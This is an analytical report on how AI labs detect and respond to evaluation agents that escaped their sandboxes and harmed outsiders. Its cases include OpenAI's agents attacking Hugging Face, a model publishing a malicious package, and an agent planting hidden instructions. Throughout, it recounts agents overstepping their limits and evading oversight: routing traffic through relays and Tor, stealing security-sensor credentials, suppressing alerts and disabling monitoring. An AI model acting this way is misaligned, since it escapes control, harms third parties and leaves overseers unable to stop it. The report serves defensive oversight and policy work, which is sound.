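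Warning an alert victim before it notices a compromise itself can be very hard. OpenAI's agents shared working Hugging Face tokens at 09:41 UTC on 10 July, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on 13 July, no later than 14:14. To warn it before then, OpenAI would have had 62 to 77 hours to recognise the attack, find the right contact and send a message. AISI, the fastest lab with usable dates, took between 54 and 84 hours just to recognise its own incident. The time from first harm to warning is a fairer measure of a lab than whether the warning came before the victim noticed, because it doesn't depend on how closely the victim was watching.

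A late warning can still be useful. Hugging Face had noticed its intruder but did not know who it was. OpenAI could later explain that the agents were trying to get answers to a test, and could say where they had left copies of what they took. A victim who knows this can concentrate on deleting the copies and replacing credentials, and has less reason to expect a ransom demand.

### Which records name the victim

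The signals described in the previous sections differ in how early they appear and in whether they say who is in danger.

| Record | Earliest useful alarm | Does it name the victim? |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity probe | Before the agent starts | No, there is no victim yet |
| Decoy in the sandbox or a shared service | Usually before contact with a third party | No |
| Identity and host records | Before contact, if the agent has to break out | Rarely |
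| Network alarm at the boundary | At first contact | Only if the agent connects directly |
| Live transcript monitor | Before contact, if the agent writes down its plan | Usually |
| Transcript review after the run | After the harm | Usually |
| Checks by a package registry or code host | During the attack | They name the package or project, but seldom the lab |
| Complaint from an outsider | During or after the attack | Yes, but the outsider may not know whom to tell |

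Most of the early alarms gave a lab enough information to stop a run, but not enough to know whom to warn. AISI's Tor alert did not show that the target was an open-source project, and OpenAI's alert of 19 July did not identify any outsider.

Network records are even less informative when agents use relays. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent retrieved Hugging Face data through an outside service that takes pictures of web pages, then read the text off the image. A log of that traffic would show requests to other companies' services. The agents' own messages were much clearer evidence. In them, the agents were asking for material from Hugging Face on 8 July, five days before Hugging Face noticed the agents.

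However, a transcript describes the victim as the agent understood it. Opus 4.7's target had the same name as a fictional company, so a reader searching for unfamiliar names could have missed it. Mythos 5 had no sign that the security company existed until the company's scanner ran the malicious package. Other transcripts may contain only a numeric address. Public registration records often trace such an address to a cloud provider, and only the provider knows which customer was using it.

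### Finding victims the lab does not know about

A lab can start by listing every outside destination its agents contacted. It would combine firewall logs, proxy logs and name lookups with the addresses in transcripts, remove the destinations that the tasks required, and check what the agents did at the rest. Anthropic began its search of 481 million transcripts in much the same way. The list should include places where agents only stored something or opened an account. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with domain name and tunnelling providers. These companies may hold records or files that the lab needs, even though the agent wasn't attacking them.

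The next search is for credentials and host names in transcripts and any files the agents left behind. Many access tokens begin with a few characters that identify the issuing company, so a program can find them quickly. Leftover credentials are urgent because others can use them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left in public.

A lab can usually tell from a token who issued it, but not who owns it. The issuer can look up the owner, cancel the token and check where else someone used it. To avoid exposing the token again, the lab can send a cryptographic fingerprint of it for the issuer to compare with its records. GitHub already sends keys that it finds in public code to the companies that issued them, so labs would not need to invent the procedure.

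When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings on 20 July, they found four matches: two stolen credentials, a storage account and the host name of OpenAI's package store. Any one match might have had another explanation, but together they left little doubt that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

The list of victims can keep growing after that. On 12 July the agents took dozens of keys for other companies' services from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could tell from its transcripts which keys the agents had taken, while Hugging Face was more likely to know what each key gave access to. They would have needed to combine this information to work out who else was at risk. Hugging Face cancelled the credentials it knew were affected and began replacing others as a precaution, which also protects against thefts that neither company has found.

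One victim may also appear in several labs' records. Irregular reports that models from a few of its customers were involved in the incident at the real domain that matched its fictional company. Each lab could see only its own runs, so Irregular was the obvious organisation to combine them and give the domain's owner one complete account rather than several partial ones.

In September, volunteers did some of this work without access to any transcripts. The Nightingale researchers rebuilt DseWiki's deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) then reported that independent researchers had found several more websites where agents had posted messages or shared data, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who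 kept finding others. By late August, OpenAI had reviewed millions of its own runs for misaligned behaviour. Searching those runs for anything an agent wrote to an outside site should have found most of these websites sooner. Either OpenAI had not run such a search or it had not published the results.

### How outsiders could recognise a lab's traffic

DseWiki's moderator had clues about who ran the agents but no obvious person to contact. Roughly half of the agents' account names referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure has many customers, so the address alone did not identify OpenAI.

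A lab could send all traffic from its evaluations through a small set of IP addresses registered in its own name, and publish the list. The registration would include an abuse contact, which is an email address or phone number for complaints. Whoever answers complaints needs to be able to find and stop the responsible run at any hour. An ordinary customer service inbox would add another delay.

There is already a convention for part of this. RFC 9511, *Attribution of Internet Probes* (2023), by Vyncke, Donnet and Iurman, is aimed at researchers who send test packets to strangers' machines to measure the internet. It offers two ways for them to identify themselves:

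- They can put a short text file at a standard location on the machine that sends the probes. The file describes the experiment and gives a contact. Someone who sees an unfamiliar address in a log can go to that address and read the file.
- They can put a contact, or a link to the description, inside the probe itself. This works even when the recipient can't retrieve anything from the sender's address.

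The convention suits simple probes better than an agent that logs in to websites and holds conversations. For web requests, a lab could add contact details to the header that tells a site what software is visiting, as many search engines' crawlers do. The lab's proxy should add them, since an agent that controls the header can remove them.

Clear labels might have saved up to a week in Hugging Face's case. Its systems turned away some agents on 10 July because their requests came from an OpenAI server. If that server's address had been on a public list of addresses used for agent tests, with an emergency number, Hugging Face would have had good reason to call OpenAI on 13 July.

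Labels may make a test less realistic. Websites may block the agent or treat it differently, and an agent that looks up its own address may realise that it is being tested and behave better. This isn't a problem in a sealed test, because outsiders see a label only if something has gone wrong. In AISI's kind of test, the systems the agent is supposed to attack are simulated and don't need labels. The agent uses the real internet mainly to download tools. Few sites would block a download because of a label, and it is reasonable for a site's owner to block a labelled hacking agent. The effect on the agent's behaviour is a real drawback, but a lab could estimate it by comparing runs with labelled and unlabelled connections inside a simulated internet.

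The more serious objection to labelling traffic is that agents use relays. If an agent sends its requests through a stranger's machine, the victim sees the stranger's address and not the label. The label still reaches the first relay, so that relay's owner can tell the victim where the traffic came from. Such tracing is realistic, since Hugging Face obtained logs from the machine that OpenAI's agents had used as a base. Tracing is much slower through several relays and usually fails through Tor, because no single Tor relay knows both the source and the destination. A lab that labels its traffic should therefore also block its agents' access to anonymity networks.

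Criminals could also forge the labels. RFC 9511 warns that recipients can't trust contact details inside a probe without confirming them. A file hosted at the sender's own address is harder to fake. In either case, a defender should block the attack before contacting the lab.

### Registries, code hosts and warning services

PyPI could not easily tell that an Anthropic model had published the malicious package, because the agent had registered with a free disposable email address. After its review, Anthropic gave PyPI technical details that could help it recognise traces of the attack.

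Finding the people who ran the package is a separate problem. Fifteen systems ran it, but Anthropic's July disclosure counted the owner of only one of them among the three affected organisations. In September, Anthropic reported that it had notified all affected parties, which may or may not include the owners of the other 14 systems. The package sent stolen credentials to a collection point the agent had set up, so the records there would be a good place to look for these owners. A registry's download logs might also help, if it keeps them long enough.

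Code hosts can also reach people whom the lab knows only by username, as GitHub did for AISI. SC Media reports that AISI also contacted two of the people involved, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

National warning services could pass a lab's warnings to organisations that have never heard of it. AISI recommends Early Warning, a free service from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Organisations register their network addresses and domain names, and the service notifies them if its sources report malicious activity affecting them. A lab could send the centre a list of addresses its agents had attacked, and the centre could check it against the register. This would reach only British organisations that had signed up, so a lab would also need contacts in other countries.

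So far these services have mostly spread general news. On 31 July, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported to Thai readers that OpenAI's agents had affected more outside organisations than OpenAI first disclosed. Such a notice raises awareness, but companies can't tell from it whether their own systems were affected.

A shared reporting centre could do more by comparing reports from victims and labs. By 6 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over its package store. Hugging Face later found that store's host name in its investigation. If both had reported their findings to the same centre, someone there could have connected them without waiting for the alert of 19 July. Irregular has called for clearer ways to share information between organisations, and recommends agreeing in advance how to share sensitive evidence such as transcripts.

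### Victims who cannot be reached

Anthropic could not immediately reach one of the organisations in its July disclosure. A small company may not publish a security contact, or may not read the mailbox it lists. A stranger's message claiming that an AI has broken into the company's servers also looks a lot like a scam.

The lab can try to reach the company through its hosting provider or domain registrar, which usually has a billing contact. It can also ask a national response team to pass on the warning, since the company can check that the team is genuine. Meanwhile, the lab can have issuers cancel stolen credentials, take down anything the agent published and restrict its own copies of the data to investigators. It can't repair the weakness that let the agent in, and criminals might find the same weakness while the owner is still unaware of it.

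Publicly naming the organisation might get its attention, but it would also show attackers where to look. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts in July to protect the affected organisations. A safer option is to publish technical traces that owners can search for in their own logs, without naming the victims.

Some owners are easier to reach than they appear. DseWiki's moderator was on the site every evening in June, deleting the agents' pages, and would probably have seen a message left there, although the wiki must have looked abandoned, with only about 20 edits in the previous decade.

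## How fast does detection need to be?

A warning lets a victim limit the damage, but it is better to stop the agent before it does serious harm. To manage that, a lab has to fit all of its own steps into the time the agent needs:

time to alert + judgement + shutdown < time from the first warning sign to serious harm

The time to alert runs from the warning sign until someone at the lab receives an alert. Judgement is the time staff take to work out what is happening and decide what to do. Shutdown lasts until the agent can no longer act, including through any access it has already gained.

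### How long the agents took

The table gives intervals from the 2026 incidents. Most come from the chronology that OpenAI published in August.

| Warning sign | Harm that followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet, 8 July | They run code in the Modal customer's application | 32 h 24 min |
| Agents share 14 working Hugging Face tokens, 10 July | A Hugging Face server discloses confidential data | 18 h 57 min |
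| The server discloses the data, 11 July | Agents run commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 h 29 min |
| Agents post instructions for breaking into the Modal customer's application, 9 July | They run code there | 4 h 58 min |
| OpenAI receives an alert, 19 July | Agents have read 956 of OpenAI's secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | 15 systems have run it | About 1 h |
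| Agents find a stranger's leaked storage login, 9 July | They upload files to the account | 45 min |
| Opus 4.7 finds a real company's website | It begins downloading users' email addresses | 7–25 min |

On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. At that pace, an alarm triggered by the break-in instructions would have come too late to protect the Modal customer, while one triggered by the internet access would have left more than a day to spare. A lab can therefore gain more time by reacting to an earlier sign than by having its staff respond faster.

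Shutdown can also take a long time. On 19 July, an administrator account that an agent had created remained for more than seven hours after the first shutdowns. When agents share what they find, stopping one may achieve little, because another can use the same password. OpenAI is building tools that can halt all evaluations of a given type, or all runs with a given kind of agent, at once.

### Harm that cannot wait for a person

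Staff would have had plenty of time to respond to the agents' slow progress towards the Modal customer, but almost none once Mythos 5 had published its package. Fifteen systems ran the package in the hour or so before the registry removed it, or one every four minutes if the installations were evenly spaced. At that rate, an alert after 30 minutes would have come too late for seven of them.

An alert when Mythos 5 first tried to register with a real email provider could have given staff time to intervene, even though the later attack left them none. The model needed an account before it could publish anything, and it spent considerable effort getting an email address for one. Anthropic writes that the lengths the model went to would probably have shown a human participant that this was no longer just an exercise. Still, the only reliable protection against this kind of harm is to block the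 action before it happens.

The time available for detection also depends on whether the agent is dealing with a person or an automated system. AISI's agent needed a maintainer to approve its code, and the maintainer refused. According to AISI, it also sent real people files for them or their AI coding tools to run, and left hidden instructions for other AI systems to follow. A person may take hours to answer a message and may become suspicious, but an automated system can run hostile code within seconds, as the security company's scanner probably did with the package from Mythos 5.

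A short delay is often acceptable for less severe harms. If an agent with permission to browse the web opens an unfamiliar public page, someone can check it later. If it tries a leaked password, the lab should pause the run automatically, because the agent may start changing things within minutes. The lab needs to block actions such as publishing software, sending files to strangers and deleting data before they happen, because nobody can reliably undo them.

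### Response targets

OpenAI has published the most specific targets. When one of its monitors flags concerning activity in an agent's transcript, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page them at any hour. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes of the page that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers. That could matter a good deal at weekends, when all of OpenAI's June and July alerts arrived.

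Together the two limits allow an hour between the flag and the decision to pause. If staff had applied them to the alert of 19 July, they would have decided by 13:03, 100 minutes before the recorded time of the theft of OpenAI's secrets. An hour would have been too long on 9 July if the first flag had come when agents found the stranger's storage login, because they used it 45 minutes later.

The 30-minute target for notification doesn't limit how long detection takes, because the 30 minutes start only when a monitor flags something. A lab that reads transcripts the next morning could always meet the target and still send notifications a day after the harm occurred.

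The pause rule improves on the response in June, when on-call staff let the run continue. A tired responder might still dismiss a port scan as normal behaviour for a hacking test. OpenAI plans to make that less likely with a list of triggers for escalation. The list includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, and the June responders had seen evidence of both.

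Anthropic has no comparable time limit for its own cyber evaluations because its live monitor is supposed to block a dangerous command before it runs. It asks outside evaluators to use a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if an agent leaves its permitted scope, but it sets no deadline for this. If an evaluator wants internet access for a pre-release model, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether out-of-scope runs can be reliably detected and halted, which is close to asking for a time limit before the test starts.

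AISI has not stated a target or said how quickly a person would respond to a flag from its planned live monitoring. It contained its July incident within an hour of the alert, which is a good result but only one case. It also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

OpenAI's August report contains no figures on how often staff meet the new targets, and Anthropic's results for its live monitors come from past incidents. To judge either system, outsiders would need to know how long real alerts took to reach someone, how long staff then took to pause the run, and how many alerts nobody answered.

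They would also need to know how often alerts failed to go out. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI also disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A target for answering alerts doesn't help when no alert is sent, so labs should also measure how long they take to notice that alerts have been suppressed or monitoring disabled.

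### The cost of stopping too often

If stopping a run cost nothing, a lab would stop at every alert. In practice, a false stop wastes computing time and staff time, and may spoil the test. Whether to pause at once or let someone look first depends on three quantities:

- p, the chance that the alert is real
- H, the extra harm a real attack would do while the lab waited for someone to look
- C, the cost of pausing a harmless run

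Pausing at once is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C.

Suppose a needless pause costs $5,000 and a real attack does another $500,000 of damage while staff investigate. These amounts are invented, but the chances in the table come from the earlier calculation about Anthropic's transcript monitors, where one alert in 236 was real before filtering and about five in 75 were real afterwards.

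| Alert | Chance that it is real | Expected harm from waiting | Expected cost of pausing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 0.4% | about $2,100 | about $5,000 |
| After filtering | 6.7% | about $33,000 | about $4,700 |

The lab should pause immediately for filtered alerts but have a person check unfiltered ones before pausing. The two approaches break even when an alert has about a 1% chance of being real.

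Two changes can move that point a long way. If the lab can freeze a run and resume it later, a false stop might cost only $500, and pausing would be worthwhile even if only one alert in 1,000 were real. If the agent is only probing slowly, waiting might cost $5,000 instead of $500,000, and the lab should then pause at once only if the alert is more likely than not to be real.

The calculation treats a dollar lost by the lab and a dollar lost by the victim as equal. A lab may not, because it pays for false stops itself while outsiders bear much of the harm from delay. If it counts only its own costs, it will wait too long. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its tighter security has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These costs are real, and a lab can see them much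 more easily than damage at a company it has never heard of.

### Is isolation more important than speed?

A sealed sandbox would make most of this unnecessary, since an agent that can't reach outsiders can't harm them, however slowly the lab reacts. Anthropic wrote in July that testing models without the usual safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is "appropriately contained". This seems right for the worst kinds of harm. Blocking the connection would have protected every system that installed the malicious package, including the first ones, which no on-call team could have acted quickly enough to save.

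However, isolation failed in several of the 2026 incidents because of software flaws at OpenAI and a misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, worked there on the problem of models that cheat their way through the infrastructure around them. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Herbert-Voss calls this "really difficult" to defend against.

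Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing, and a lab that trusts it completely has little reason to read the transcripts. Anthropic took months to find its incidents partly because it believed the agents were offline.

Isolation and monitoring work best together. Suppose isolation fails in one evaluation out of 50, and monitoring stops the agent in time in 80% of those cases. Harm then reaches an outsider in one evaluation out of 250. Without monitoring, the lab would have to make isolation failures five times rarer to get the same result. This assumes that whatever defeats the sandbox doesn't also defeat the monitor. That is far from certain, since OpenAI's agents stole credentials for its security sensors on 19 July. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective, so that an attacker has to get past all of them.

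Even imperfect isolation gives a lab more time, as OpenAI's repaired package store did for 47 hours in July. If a lab has to choose what to work on next month, it should probably seal the sandbox first, because that prevents the fastest kinds of harm and makes the rest easier to detect. It should not run the test until someone is also watching for breaches.

### When legal deadlines start

Current law regulates how soon companies report certain incidents, which is different from how soon they notice them. Four sets of rules are most relevant.

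| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers a critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | When the developer learns of an incident, or of facts that make it reasonable to believe one occurred |
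| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary | Companies that sign it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the company becomes aware that its model was involved |
| The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity | Organisations in the sectors it covers | An early warning in 24 hours, a fuller notice in 72 hours, and a final report a month after that notice | When the organisation becomes aware of a significant incident |

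NIS2 mainly concerns organisations whose own systems or services are affected, so a victim may have to report an attack before the lab whose agent carried it out knows about it. The EU code's five-day limit seems to fit the attack on Hugging Face most closely, because it covers cyberattacks.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, was the first law of its kind in the United States, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is worded more narrowly than KQED suggests, covering models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring during a test designed to elicit this behaviour. In either case, the 15-day reporting deadline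 did not apply, because nobody is known to have been hurt.

When the law does apply, the developer reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the report is exempt from the state's public records law. California requires companies to disclose certain data breaches publicly, so a company that an agent has broken into may have to disclose the breach even though the lab that ran the agent does not have to.

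All four clocks start when someone learns something, which is sensible, since nobody can report what they don't know. But a lab therefore gains nothing by looking early, and one that never reads its transcripts never has a deadline. For example, two labs' agents might each cause a reportable incident on 1 April. One lab discovers its incident on 4 April and has to report it to California by 19 April. The other doesn't read its transcripts until 24 July, so its report isn't due until 8 August. Both obey the law, although the second report may arrive 111 days after the first.

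Even when a lab looks for harm, it can be unclear when the reporting period starts. If the attack on Hugging Face had been reportable, OpenAI could have argued that it discovered the incident on 20 July, making its report due on 4 August. The port-scan alert of 27 June could not have started the reporting period, because the harm to Hugging Face had not yet happened. A regulator might have said that the alert should have been enough to reveal the agents' behaviour, but a reporting rule cannot account for a missed chance to prevent an incident.

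New York's wording is somewhat stricter, because a lab can't delay the deadline by leaving a clear case unclassified. It still doesn't require anyone to look for the facts.

If the clock started at the moment of harm instead, a lab facing a penalty for late reporting might avoid searching its old records. Anthropic's report of its January incident, for example, would have been months overdue when staff found the incident in August. A better rule would keep the deadline tied to discovery but require the report to give the dates of both the harm and the discovery, so that regulators could see which labs are slow to detect harm without punishing them for finding old incidents. A separate rule could require labs to review transcripts within a fixed time after each run.

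### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Neither sets a deadline for noticing an attack, so the state can ask a court to consider the whole period before OpenAI recognised what had happened. SB 53's reporting deadline does not cover that period.

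Monitoring is central to the state's case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it conducted its tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It cites the days OpenAI took to learn of the attack as evidence of "alarming gaps" in security and monitoring. If a court accepts this argument, a lab that promises close supervision could be liable for failing to provide it, even if no law requires that supervision.

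The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had already found agents attacking the company's own systems, and they contacted Hugging Face themselves. The report's version makes OpenAI's handling of 20 July look a little better, but it doesn't do the same for the missed warnings of May and June.

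The state and OpenAI also disagree about whether the attack was foreseeable. The state says it was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. In its report, OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. But staff had already seen agents exchanging messages, so by July at least that part of the combination was no longer a surprise.

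OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Other labs had similar incidents, and several took longer to notice them. That makes it harder to call OpenAI unusually slow, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's monitoring was adequate.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, outsiders have no information about how quickly OpenAI noticed at least 53 of them. Many may have been minor or never left the company's own network. California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knows about.

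The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 each from the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000. It might instead count the number of misleading statements, for example. The request for court orders could matter more, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it runs and monitors its tests. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

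The suit gives labs a reason to detect harm early, but it could also make them more reluctant to search for old incidents or admit to them. A court or regulator could reduce that risk by lowering penalties for labs that search promptly and fully disclose what they find.

### Proposals for a monitoring standard

In August, OpenAI proposed that California strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as break-ins or access to confidential information, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. The monitoring requirement would fill the main gap in the reporting deadlines, because a lab would have to look for harm as well as report what it found. Quiroz-Gutierrez's account of the proposal mentions no limit on how long detection may take, so a lab could perhaps comply by reviewing transcripts weeks later.

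In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new AI safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order followed alarm about the incidents and revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, that California's decisions could have effects well beyond the state.

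A useful standard would test how quickly a lab can stop a harmful action, rather than count its monitoring tools. Before an evaluation, the lab would list the most serious things the agent could do to outsiders and estimate how quickly it could do them. The lab would then stage a harmless imitation of each and time how long staff took to stop it. If they took longer than the estimate, the lab would have to block that type of action in advance or cut off the connection the action needs.

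Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, objects that requirements like OpenAI's could protect established companies from competition. Smaller developers would have to pay for the staff, technology and committees that OpenAI already has. OpenAI made a similar argument when it lobbied against state rules in 2025. Kimura still accepts that increasingly capable models may need these safeguards.

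The rule would be less of a burden if its requirements depended on how a company runs its tests. A small developer with a sealed test environment could rely largely on an alarm for outside connections. A company that gives a hacking agent open internet access would need live monitoring and someone on call with the authority to stop the test.
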